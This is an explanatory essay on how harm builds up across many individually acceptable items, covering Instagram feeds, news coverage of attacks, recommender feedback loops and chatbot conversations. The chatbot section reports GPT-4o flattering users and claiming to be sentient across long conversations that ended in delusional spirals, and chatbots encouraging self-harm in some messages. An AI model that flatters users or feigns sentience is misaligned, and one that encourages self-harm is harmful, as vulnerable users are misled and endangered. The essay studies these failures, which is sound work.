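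Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Staff then checked a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months for "eating disorder adjacent" content, such as posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating. This content made up 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of those seen by the others.

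If both groups saw equal numbers of posts, the average for the whole sample was about 4.7%, which isn't representative of either group. The 223 teenagers made up 19% of the sample but received 43% of the content.

The gap extended beyond body image. Posts in Meta's broader sensitive categories, such as risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the dissatisfied teenagers saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. Instagram's rules allowed these posts, though the study's examples included fight videos and a close-up of a woman's lacerated neck.

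Meta's existing screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the sensitive content. The researchers called this "not necessarily surprising", because engineers had built the tools to find rule violations and had only recently started work on a detector for this material. If the tools caught 1.5% of the sensitive content in both groups, they would have flagged about 0.4% of the dissatisfied teenagers' feeds and 0.2% of everyone else's. A company that saw only those figures would probably conclude that both groups were seeing very little sensitive content.

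Meta's study does not show that the posts made anyone feel worse, because it only observed what teenagers had already seen. Allen, Watts and Rand could measure cause and effect because they decided at random who saw which headline. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, and that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking the material out. The posts might also make those teenagers feel worse. Or the teenagers may never have searched for anything but paused slightly longer on such posts, and the ranking system showed them more.

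Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see on Instagram. A randomised trial could have tested whether this reduction made teenagers feel better about their bodies, which the reduction alone does not establish.

### Did the teenagers look for it?

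Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, doubted that searching explained much, since people get a lot of what they see on social media from the feed. A large English survey offers an indirect test of this. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (2026), Bear, Soneson and colleagues surveyed pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges, most of them in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Of the 28,797 who answered whether they had come across content about self-harm in the past month, 34.5% said they had.

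Those pupils could tick any number of explanations for how they had come across it. About 66% said it had appeared in their feed or as a suggestion, and 23.5% said someone had embedded it in unrelated content. 7.5% had searched for it, and 8.1% had received it from someone else. Nearly three-quarters of the exposed pupils had come across it only in ways they had not chosen.

This makes it unlikely that most teenagers who see such content went looking for it, though those who saw it often were more likely to have done so. Of the pupils who encountered it only by chance, 59% saw it just once or twice in the month, compared with 30% of those who found it only by searching. More than 40% of the search-only group saw it several times, as did more than 40% of pupils who came across it by several routes, most of whom had done something deliberate. These two groups were 15% of everyone exposed but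 about a third of those who saw the content several times. They also had worse symptoms of depression than pupils who encountered it by chance.

So the typical exposed pupil probably did not seek the content out, though heavily exposed pupils probably did to some extent. The 223 teenagers in Meta's study may be more like the heavily exposed pupils. Bear and colleagues suggest that searching and passive exposure may reinforce each other, since a search can change what a platform later recommends, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot test this.

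The comparison has other limits. The pupils were describing self-harm content on any platform, not body-image posts on Instagram. They were asked what they had "come across", so some who had searched for it may have answered no. The survey also did not record what the content was. In an earlier round in 2023, about two-thirds of the pupils who gave reasons for seeking out self-harm content mentioned something potentially positive, such as finding support, so some of what they found may have helped them.

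Even if all of Meta's 223 teenagers had wanted to see these posts, the feed could have harmed them, depending on what they would have seen without it. The feed added little harm if they would have searched for the same posts anyway, but it may have added a lot if it showed them thirty such posts a week when they would otherwise have seen ten.

Mild and severe content also tend to reach the same people. Revealing Reality's *Suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorders*, a survey of British children about one week online, found that 28% of those who had seen content promoting eating disorders had also seen dieting or calorie-restriction content at least ten times on one platform. Removing only the worst posts would still leave that 28% with the dieting content. Among children with low wellbeing, 18% had seen content encouraging self-harm, compared with 3% of those with high wellbeing.

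### Why prevalence and surveys disagree

Platforms can also ask people what happened to them. Meta did this in 2021 with an internal survey of Instagram users called BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineering and product leader at Meta, told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that about one in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. He objected that Meta judged its safety by the prevalence of content that met its narrow definitions of a violation, when it could have set targets for the experiences that young people reported.

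Independent researchers have since run similar surveys. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) describes one that Stanford led with colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) and New York University. The survey asked 472 American teenagers about 20 platforms. They reported the most unwanted contact and sexual advances on Snapchat. On Instagram, they reported more unwanted sexual images, violent images and content that made them feel worse about themselves. Ravi Iyer of USC, a co-author of the study, had testified as an expert witness in a recent trial involving Meta.

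*Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 482 teenagers from the same panel. In the previous four weeks, 13.5% had seen unwanted sexual images online, 10.5% had seen violent imagery and 9.6% had seen content encouraging self-harm. With a sample this small, each figure could easily be off by a few points.

Prevalence figures are usually fractions of 1%, but they are shares of views, whereas surveys report the share of people who saw something harmful. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees 2,800 in four weeks. If unwanted sexual images fell on users at random, 13.5% of people viewing at that rate would see at least one in four weeks even if only about one view in 19,000 contained one.

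By the same arithmetic, if 0.2% of views were violent and were spread randomly across users, the average person would see between five and six violent posts in four weeks, and over 99% of people would see at least one. Only 10.5% of the teenagers reported seeing any. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Meta's figure covers Facebook users of all ages and the survey covers American teenagers on many platforms. But the gap is large enough to suggest either that violent posts are concentrated on a minority of users or that many people forget them or don't mind them. If the 10.5% received all of these views, they would each have seen an average of about 53 violent posts, or nearly two a day.

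The two measures also differ in who makes the judgment, since a reviewer or model decides whether a post breaks a written rule for prevalence, while users decide whether an experience was bad in a survey. A classmate's holiday photos break no rule, but they may make a teenager feel worse about herself. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys said that posts or messages had done so. Unwanted advances often arrive in private messages, which a sample of feed views would leave out.

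Some harms involve no violating item. More than 40% of TikTok users in the survey said the app had disrupted their sleep. A platform could remove every violating video without changing that number, because any video a teenager enjoys enough can keep her awake.

Surveys count bad experiences that do no lasting damage and miss harm that people do not notice. Few of the millions who saw the headline about the doctor would have called it a bad experience, even if it put them off a vaccine that would have protected them. The fact-checkers' flags missed that effect, and a survey of bad experiences would have missed it too.

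## What do repetition and feedback add to a feed of acceptable items?

After a terrorist attack, some people watch footage of it for hours a day. Most of the footage is legitimate news, and a single clip may do a viewer little harm. Researchers can therefore study a whole population in which people see very different amounts of similar, permitted material in the same week. They can seldom do this with dieting videos.

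### Hours of coverage after the Boston bombings

For *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014), Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the April 2013 attack. Participants estimated how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombings in the week after the attack, across television, radio, print, online news and social media. They also rated how often they had experienced each of 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge. Total scores could range from 30 to 180 and averaged 43.

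| Daily hours of coverage | Extra points on the stress scale | Odds of high acute stress, relative to the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 to 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 to 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 or more | 15.9 | 9.6 |

These figures adjust for earlier diagnoses of anxiety or depression, direct exposure to the bombings, exposure to previous disasters, and demographics. The last odds ratio is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 24.4) because only about 4.5% of the sample had high acute stress.

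Direct exposure to the bombings went with about 6 extra points, far fewer than six hours of daily coverage did. But of the roughly 450 people whom the study counted as directly exposed, only about 53 had been at or near the site. Most of the others had someone close to them there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that watching the news was worse than being there.

Stress rose fairly steadily with hours of coverage, by about 1.4 points per hour among people with no direct exposure. The same pattern would appear if each hour simply added the same amount of stress. The study supports keeping a total for each person, but it doesn't show that the sixth hour does more damage than the first, as the earlier example with same-theme pairs assumed. The measure of dose is also crude. Holman and colleagues added up hours across media, so an hour spent scrolling through social media with the television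 on counted as two, and some totals exceeded 24 hours a day.

A little evidence suggests that earlier exposure makes people more sensitive. According to *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), a later review by the same team, residents of Boston and New York who had watched previous disasters live reported more stress after the marathon bombings. But in the 2014 study's national analysis, having watched the Sandy Hook school shooting live made no detectable difference after adjustment.

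### Did the coverage cause the stress?

People who were badly shaken by the bombings may have watched more news in order to cope. Holman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that distress and watching increase each other. Most of the panel had reported their television habits and any diagnosis of anxiety or depression before the bombings, and adjusting for these barely changed the results. But this adjustment can't account for how frightened people were on the day, which could vary even among those with no diagnosis.

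Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019) followed the same panel for three years in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*. Their analysis includes 4,165 people who answered at least two of four surveys, the last of which began five days after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. People who had watched more coverage of the Boston bombings had more post-traumatic symptoms six months later (a correlation of 0.33). Those with more symptoms worried more about future events at the two-year mark (0.44). Those who worried more went on to watch more coverage of the Orlando shooting (0.23) and had more acute stress after it (0.48).

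Because the watching came first, the later symptoms can't have caused it, but the two could share a cause. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for earlier diagnoses and past experience of violence, but not for how distressed people were in the first days after the bombings, and that distress could have led to both the watching and the symptoms.

Holman and colleagues set up an earlier panel after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its data come closer to separating the effect of how much coverage people watched from the effect of their prior state. People who watched more television coverage in the first week had larger increases in post-traumatic symptoms over the next three years, even after adjusting for their acute stress. If the coverage caused some of that acute stress, the adjusted result would leave out part of the coverage's effect.

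Another way to deal with differences between people is to compare each person with themselves. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* did this with Boston-area residents who visited a laboratory three times around the first anniversary of the bombings. In periods with more coverage of the marathon, they reported less distress and startled less strongly. A fixed trait such as an anxious temperament can't explain this, though other things that change around an anniversary might. Only the startle result would survive a correction for the number of tests.

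The study's title suggests that its results may conflict with the other findings because hours of coverage don't measure what people saw. A week of footage of the explosions and a week of stories about survivors running again could take the same number of hours. Holman and colleagues also report that people who more often saw bloody images of the bombings had more symptoms six months later, whatever their total hours of coverage. A platform that counted every item about the marathon as the same dose would miss both of these differences in content.

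Randomised experiments could settle whether the amount of exposure matters, but few exist. According to the 2024 review, most experiments on violent media use fictional images. The few that use real ones mainly recruited small groups of students and asked how unpleasant a picture was, or how angry it made them, rather than measuring lasting distress. The association between distress and hours of coverage is fairly robust, and *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder* found it again in China early in the COVID-19 outbreak. How much of the association is causal remains uncertain.

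### The Molly Russell inquest and limits on similar videos

Molly Russell was a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of these (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, an average of nearly 12 a day.

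Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of such material, some of which she had not requested, and that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. An inquest reaches its findings on the balance of probabilities, from evidence about one person, so it can't establish how much each post contributed or how the same feed would have affected someone else. Some of the posts also broke Instagram's rules, so not everything she saw was mild. But the finding concerned the combined effect of the material, which a separate score for each post would not measure.

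TikTok and YouTube now limit runs of videos that they consider acceptable individually. *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law* (Baghdasaryan, 2025), by a lawyer who works for Meta's Oversight Board, quotes TikTok's announcement from 2021. TikTok was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of videos on themes such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, which might be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". In 2023 YouTube announced limits for American teenagers on repeated recommendations of videos that compare physical features, idealise particular body weights or fitness levels, or show intimidation. It later extended the limits to other countries.

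How much such a limit reduces cumulative exposure depends on what it counts. A rule against two dieting videos in a row would break up clusters but still allow every second video to be about dieting, or 150 of the 300 that someone might watch in a week. Capping dieting videos at 5% of the feed would allow only 15.

Baghdasaryan cites no measurement of how TikTok's or YouTube's limits affected people's feeds or moods. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's test of a related rule. The rule applied to videos that probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook allowed. Users qualified for the test if such videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. Facebook multiplied the videos' ranking scores by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and did not change the ranking for another 37,000.

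Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material than the second, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The rule depends on cumulative exposure, so the same video keeps its normal rank for someone who has seen few others like it. The published results cover views and interactions, but not whether anyone felt better.

### How a slight preference grows

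Facebook's researchers ran that test because they suspected that a feed could turn a slight interest into a strong one. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that dieting videos make up a share p of someone's feed, and that in each round the share grows by

0.3 × p × (1 − p)

The growth is slow when p is small, because the person sees few dieting videos to respond to. It is slow again when p is close to 1, because few other videos remain to be displaced. (The 0.3 is invented.)

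| Round | Dieting videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 96% |

If each feed contains 100 videos and each video has a harm score of 0.1, every feed has a total score of 10. But by the end of the tenth feed, the person has seen about 177 dieting videos, compared with 50 if the share had stayed at 5%. If pairs of videos on the same theme do extra harm, the change is even larger, because five dieting videos make 10 pairs and 45 make 990.

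The result is sensitive to the growth rate. At 0.15 instead of 0.3, the share reaches only 18% after ten rounds.

Kalimeris and colleagues explain where such growth might come from. In their model, a recommender system describes each video by a list of numbers, such as how violent or how funny it is, and each user by a matching list of how much they value each feature. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score s. This score predicts what the user will like, and has nothing to do with harm. The predicted chance that the user likes the video is

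1 / (1 + e^−s)

The system picks each video at random, with a chance proportional to e^(βs), where s is the video's score and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. If one video scores 1 and another scores 0, the first is 1.6 times as likely to appear when β is 0.5, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 2. As β rises, the highest-scoring videos take up more of the feed.

The model's main assumption is drift, which means that people like videos with positive scores more than the system predicts, and videos with negative scores less. For a video with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like. With drift at a medium setting, the true chance is about 79%. The system receives more likes than it predicted, so it raises the score. But the true chance has also risen, so the new prediction is too low again.

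Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the range of videos available, this process never settles. Only a user with no preferences at all would stay the same, and a user who starts with any preference moves further away from that state. The drift slows as scores become extreme, but it doesn't stop.

The proof depends on the assumption that drift always reinforces a preference. But people can get bored of dieting videos, and the model has no term for that. The proof shows that a feed can amplify a preference without anyone intending it to, but not how often this happens.

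In one simulation, 1% of the catalogue's 100,000 items were problematic, and the simulated users began with tastes that matched those items. The chance that the system would recommend a problematic item kept rising. The same happened when the researchers cut the share to 0.1%. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones contributed to the rise, because a user's liking for them moved the recommendations closer to the problematic items.

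A platform could therefore remove nine-tenths of its problematic content and still lead an interested user to the rest. In other simulations, the feed stayed more varied when the researchers made the system learn more slowly from each response. Facebook's experiment used a simpler way to weaken the loop in a working product: it lowered the scores of problematic videos for heavily exposed users.

### Choosing recommendations for the tastes they produce

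If recommendations change what people want, a platform could take this into account when it chooses them. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, work out how. Their recommender never shows a harmful item. The user either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and finds something independently, and only an independent choice can be harmful. So

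chance of harm = chance of ignoring the recommendation × chance that an independent choice is harmful

The platform tries to maximise the chance of acceptance minus λ times the chance of harm, where λ is the weight it gives to avoiding harm.

If tastes are fixed, the platform can't affect the second factor. It can only make the user less likely to ignore its recommendations, by showing the items they are most likely to choose. Chee and colleagues prove that this ordinary engagement ranking is optimal for every value of λ. A company could therefore add a large harm penalty to its objective without changing its recommendations.

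The answer changes if people's tastes move towards what they watch. Suppose the platform can recommend a permitted action film, which resembles the very violent films available elsewhere, or a comedy, which doesn't. With fixed tastes, 30% of the user's independent choices would be harmful. If the user's tastes adapt, a diet of action films raises this to 50% and a diet of comedies lowers it to 10%. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the chance of acceptance stays the same.)

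| | Action film | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the user accepts it | 80% | 75% |
| Chance of harm if tastes are fixed | 20% × 0.3 = 6% | 25% × 0.3 = 7.5% |
| Chance of harm once tastes adapt | 20% × 0.5 = 10% | 25% × 0.1 = 2.5% |

With λ at 1, the action film beats the comedy by 0.74 to 0.675 if tastes are fixed, but loses by 0.70 to 0.725 once tastes adapt. Neither film is harmful, so a harm score for each could not reveal this reversal.

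Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious remedy, ranking for the user's current tastes and ranking again each time those tastes settle, can be arbitrarily far from the best policy. Each ranking treats the user's tastes as fixed, so the system chooses the most clickable items whatever the value of λ. Their method instead evaluates each policy using the tastes it would eventually produce. It calculates how a small change in the recommendations would shift those tastes and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

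They tested the method on films, with tastes estimated from real ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for violence, sex, drugs or a similar category. Compared with ranking by the users' original tastes, the new method lowered the chance of choosing such a film by about 15% to 31% across five genres. It also raised the chance that users accepted a recommendation, so the platform did not lose clicks by avoiding harm. In science fiction, the chance of harm fell from 5.4% to 3.7%, and acceptance rose from 75% to 81%.

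The simulated users followed the rule of attraction that the method assumed, with strengths the researchers chose, so the results show what a platform could gain if it knew how recommendations change people's tastes. A platform that got the rule wrong could steer users toward worse tastes. Using the right rule would still mean deliberately shaping what users want, and some people would object to that even if it reduced harm.

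### Thirty rounds on YouTube

*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, studied feedback on YouTube using automated accounts. Each account first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Harmful videos (involving physical danger, sexual content, or hate and harassment) made up 0%, 25% or 50% of this history. Each account then went through 30 rounds in which it received recommendations, picked one and watched it before receiving new ones.

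A program on the user's side could change the list before the account picked from it. *Downranking* sorted the whole list from lowest harm score to highest. *Replacement* swapped each video scoring above the flagging threshold of 0.8 for a random harmless one. A third group of accounts received the list unchanged. The researchers tested all three on YouTube's homepage and its "Up Next" list, with 1,000 accounts in each of 18 conditions.

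They measured the share of harmful videos in YouTube's original list, before the program altered it. This shows whether the changes had led YouTube to recommend fewer harmful videos. In the homepage results below, the first figure is the change in this share from start to end, in percentage points, and the figure in brackets is the average share over all 30 rounds.

| Harmful share of the viewing history | Unchanged list | Replacement | Downranking |
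|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 (7.3%) | +2.3 (7.1%) | +0.8 (6.2%) |
| 25% | +0.6 (8.5%) | +0.3 (8.1%) | −0.9 (7.4%) |
| 50% | −1.7 (10.2%) | −2.2 (9.6%) | −3.1 (8.7%) |

Downranking improved both figures significantly in every row. Replacement reduced cumulative exposure less, and its effect on the change from start to end was not statistically significant. Harmful videos were already rare on the Up Next list. Downranking cut their average share there by 22% to 25%, for example from 1.06% to 0.80% for accounts with a 25% harmful history, but neither method significantly affected the change from start to end.

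Downranking worked better than replacing the flagged videos. Li and colleagues suggest that random replacements added noise to the viewing history, which made YouTube's later recommendations less predictable. A simpler explanation is that replacement affected only the videos above the threshold, fewer than one in ten, and left the rest in the same order. Downranking also moved a video with a score of 0.5 below one with a score of 0.1. Because the accounts were more likely to pick videos near the top, downranking gave them a milder viewing history. If this is right, the unflagged videos that people watch affect how many harmful ones YouTube recommends later.

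The absolute percentages are less reliable than the comparisons. The classifier used only titles and descriptions, and in testing it labelled 22 of 280 harmless videos (about 8%) as harmful. It flagged a similar share of homepage videos, so some of that figure is probably error, although the error rate must have been lower on the Up Next list, where it flagged only about 1% of videos. The same classifier was also used to sort the videos and measure the result, so part of the improvement might be a shift in YouTube's recommendations towards videos with innocent titles.

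These figures also measure exposure rather than harm, since no person watched the videos. A fall from 8.5% to 7.4% could matter a great deal to someone recovering from an eating disorder and not at all to most other people. The overall reduction came mainly from videos involving physical danger, and the effect of the interventions was too small to detect within any one of the three categories.

### Do people choose their feeds?

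One objection is that people get the feeds they ask for. Even Kalimeris and colleagues write that how far preferences are amplified is "ultimately up to the user", because in their model a user whose tastes don't drift does not end up in a loop. If someone watches forty dieting videos because they like them, the feed may only have made those videos easier to find.

The choice at each step is real, but it depends on what the feed showed before. In the dieting example, the person might have been content with a 5% share and never have chosen 45% if offered it at the start. Clicks can also misrepresent what people want. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) raises the possibility that a system amplifies interactions that don't reflect a user's true preferences. Facebook's experiment offers some support for this. Heavily exposed users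 interacted slightly more when they were shown less borderline nudity, but they should have become less active if they had wanted all of it. This evidence isn't strong, because people may enjoy such videos without wanting friends to see them like or comment on them.

A second objection is that fake accounts exaggerate drift. A script can watch one kind of video a hundred times in a row, while a person gets bored, searches for something else, taps "not interested" or stops watching. Very few real users resemble accounts that an audit has trained on a history in which half the videos are harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated behaviour can't capture the complexity of real use.

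The experiment's accounts might also understate drift for some people. They picked videos by position in the list, regardless of content, and each video was 90% as likely to be picked as the one above it. The experiment therefore tested how YouTube adapts to what someone watches, without the effect of that person's preferences on what they watch next. Someone drawn to a theme would pick it out from further down the list and probably drift faster than these accounts did, while someone who disliked it would drift more slowly.

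In the unchanged feeds, harmful recommendations increased for accounts with a clean history but decreased for accounts with the worst history, as if both were moving towards a typical homepage. There was no sign of runaway growth. This would be expected if large drift requires a viewer whose tastes also change, but it isn't evidence that such viewers are common.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers on Amazon and listeners on the music service Last.fm, using real purchase and listening records. At each step, a simulated user either took a recommendation or chose independently, and the researchers varied how often each happened. In every recommender system they tried, each simulated user's consumption became less diverse over time. Choosing independently more often changed how diverse it was at the start but did not stop the decline.

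This appears to answer the first objection, but part of the result may come from how the model represents independent choice. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from what they had consumed before and another 40% from what was popular with everyone, so their own choices could also have narrowed. The result also concerns narrower taste in music, which isn't a harm in itself.

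Studies of real users have had mixed results. Barlacchi and colleagues note that some large studies find no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes, while others find that chains of recommendations lead to more extreme content. Both findings could be true if most people's feeds drift very little and a few people's drift a long way. An average over all users would then show almost no effect, just as the average for Meta's whole sample of teenagers did not reflect how much body-focused content the most dissatisfied ones were seeing.

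## What does scoring a chatbot one reply at a time miss?

A feed chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person in response to what they just said. The reply's effect depends on who reads it and what came before it, and a harm score may reflect neither.

Suppose someone asks how to get out of credit card debt quickly, and the chatbot recommends putting every spare dollar towards the card with the highest interest rate. This standard advice suits a person with a steady salary and some savings. A person with no savings and a chronic illness could follow it and have nothing left for the next medical bill. The advice would be even worse for someone who had said earlier in the conversation that they were skipping meals to keep up with the payments. A rater who sees only the question and the reply has to score all three cases the same.

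### The same advice for different readers

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a chatbot's reply depends on who reads it. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into 48 questions about health and money that almost anyone might ask. They then put the questions to GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients who might have asked these questions. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, poor health and nobody to turn to.

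Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the reply included adequate warnings. It rated the same replies for a generic user and for particular clients.

| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the client's profile | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | About 5 |
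| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

These are rounded averages. On this scale 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", so the ratings made without a profile were about right, or slightly too strict, for the clients who needed the least protection. An average over everyone would hide the problem, as with Meta's survey of teenagers.

Part of the fall may have little to do with the quality of the replies. Someone who is one bill away from eviction has more to lose from any financial decision, so even the best advice could receive a lower rating. To measure how much of the danger was avoidable, the researchers would have needed to compare each reply with the best one a chatbot could have given that client. If the best reply would have rated 4, for example, a better reply could have avoided only one of the two lost points.

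The use of o3 as the judge is another weakness. Kempermann and colleagues refined their instructions to o3 by reading its reasoning, but they did not formally check its ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. They point out that the pattern held for all three chatbots on both subjects, but o3 produced all six sets of ratings. If it marks replies down whenever a profile mentions poverty or illness, the same fall would appear in every set. Vulnerable people are very likely at greater risk from generic advice, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

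### Why adding context to the question did not close the gap

People often tell a chatbot about themselves when they ask for advice, which might solve the problem. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to the question. They chose the facts using two rankings of 14 kinds of fact, such as income. Professionals ranked them by how much each mattered for safe advice, and regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each.

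When the question included five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating o3 gave without a profile.

Users planned to mention mostly the same facts that the professionals chose. Their top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones, and using one list rather than the other made no significant difference.

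One possible explanation is that five facts are too few. The judge had all 14, and a highly vulnerable client's risk comes from the combination of facts. A chatbot that knows about the debt and the income, but not the illness, might still recommend spending the savings. Or the chatbots may have had the facts they needed and failed to use them. Giving them all 14 would help distinguish these explanations, but Kempermann and colleagues stopped at five because few people would volunteer more in a first message.

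The two explanations call for different remedies. If facts are missing, the chatbot should ask more questions before it gives advice. If it ignores facts it already has, its developer needs to change the training. Memory features, which carry information from one conversation to the next, could also supply missing facts, but users would give up some privacy. The study did not test these features.

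### Flattery in 391,562 messages

The evidence so far about whole conversations comes from people whose conversations went badly. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Many came from a support group, and one of the 19 died by suicide. All the histories showed signs of delusional thinking, such as the belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot had become conscious.

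The histories contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain and had a language model apply them, reading each message together with the three before it. On a test sample, the language model agreed with the majority of human annotators about 78% of the time, although agreement was much lower for some codes.

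More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. (The paper also gives a figure of over 70%, apparently because it weights participants equally.) The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

The sycophancy category is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just said, which accounted for 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Good listeners do this too, and it isn't necessarily against anyone's interest.

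One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". A rater who read only that reply would probably think it overenthusiastic, and might prefer a more measured one, but would have little reason to flag it. The effect could be very different on someone who had read similar praise every day for a month. The chatbot's earlier praise also becomes part of the input for its next reply. If each compliment makes the next one easier to believe, the messages interact in the same way as the dieting videos that did more harm in pairs.

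Severe failures were far rarer than sycophancy. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%, or about seven. A good classifier should catch replies like those, and blocking one could save a life. But if half of all the messages came from chatbots, over 150,000 chatbot messages contained some marker of sycophancy. A filter for dangerous replies would have let nearly all of them through.

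### What the histories of harmed users cannot show

Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, so their figures cannot show which messages are warning signs. The value of a warning sign depends on a ratio:

odds of harm given the sign = odds of harm beforehand × (share of harmed users with the sign ÷ share of unharmed users with it)

The study estimates how often harmed users receive a given kind of message, but not how often other users do. In 18 of the 19 histories, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 suffers this kind of harm, that nearly all of them receive such a message, and that 5% of other users do too. A user who received one would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of being among those harmed, and a company that sent an alert for each user who received one would send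 about 500 alerts for each user harmed.

If GPT-4o flattered everyone equally, measuring flattery would not help identify who was at risk. The flattery could still be a cause of the harm, just as a food served to everyone can harm only those allergic to it. So a comparison group would help a company find the people at risk, but would not show whether the chatbot's behaviour had harmed them.

The direction of influence is also unclear. After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Affection may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to express it. Users also influenced what the chatbots said. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too.

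Moore and colleagues left out chat histories that showed no evidence of delusion, so all 19 histories show it because of how the sample was chosen. They had no medical diagnoses, and few participants gave their age. They acknowledge that such cases may be rare and that their results are correlations. Still, the histories show that someone can receive tens of thousands of messages, most of them unremarkable individually, and end up in a very bad state.

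### Do tests of single replies pick the safest chatbot?

Single replies are easy to test. If the chatbots that do best on them also do best in conversation, a company could use single-reply scores to choose between models, even if the scores overstated how safe the models are.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on two safety tests. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most are now several generations old. One test had 715 single messages from imaginary Chinese teenagers. The other had 100 scripted conversations of four user messages each, in which a safe answer depended on something the teenager had said earlier. A judge model scored answers from −2 (clearly helping with something dangerous) to +2 (safe and useful).

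In one script, the teenager admits to borrowing money from a classmate and secretly using family money. In the next message, which is the last, they write that a livestream starts again tonight and that they want to send the host more gifts to win back their place on a fan leaderboard. A cheerful reply about sticking to a budget for the gifts would let them keep spending other people's money, but it might seem adequate to someone who read only the last message.

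The models' rankings on single messages and in conversation had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The model that ranked first on single messages ranked third in conversation. Another went from sixth to first, and another from third to eighth. A company could usually have used the single-message test to avoid the worst models, but it could not have relied on the test to find the best one.

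Some of this reshuffling comes from the different questions in the two tests rather than from the conversation history. Even two sets of single messages would produce somewhat different rankings. A test that isolated the effect of history would give each model the same final message with and without the earlier ones.

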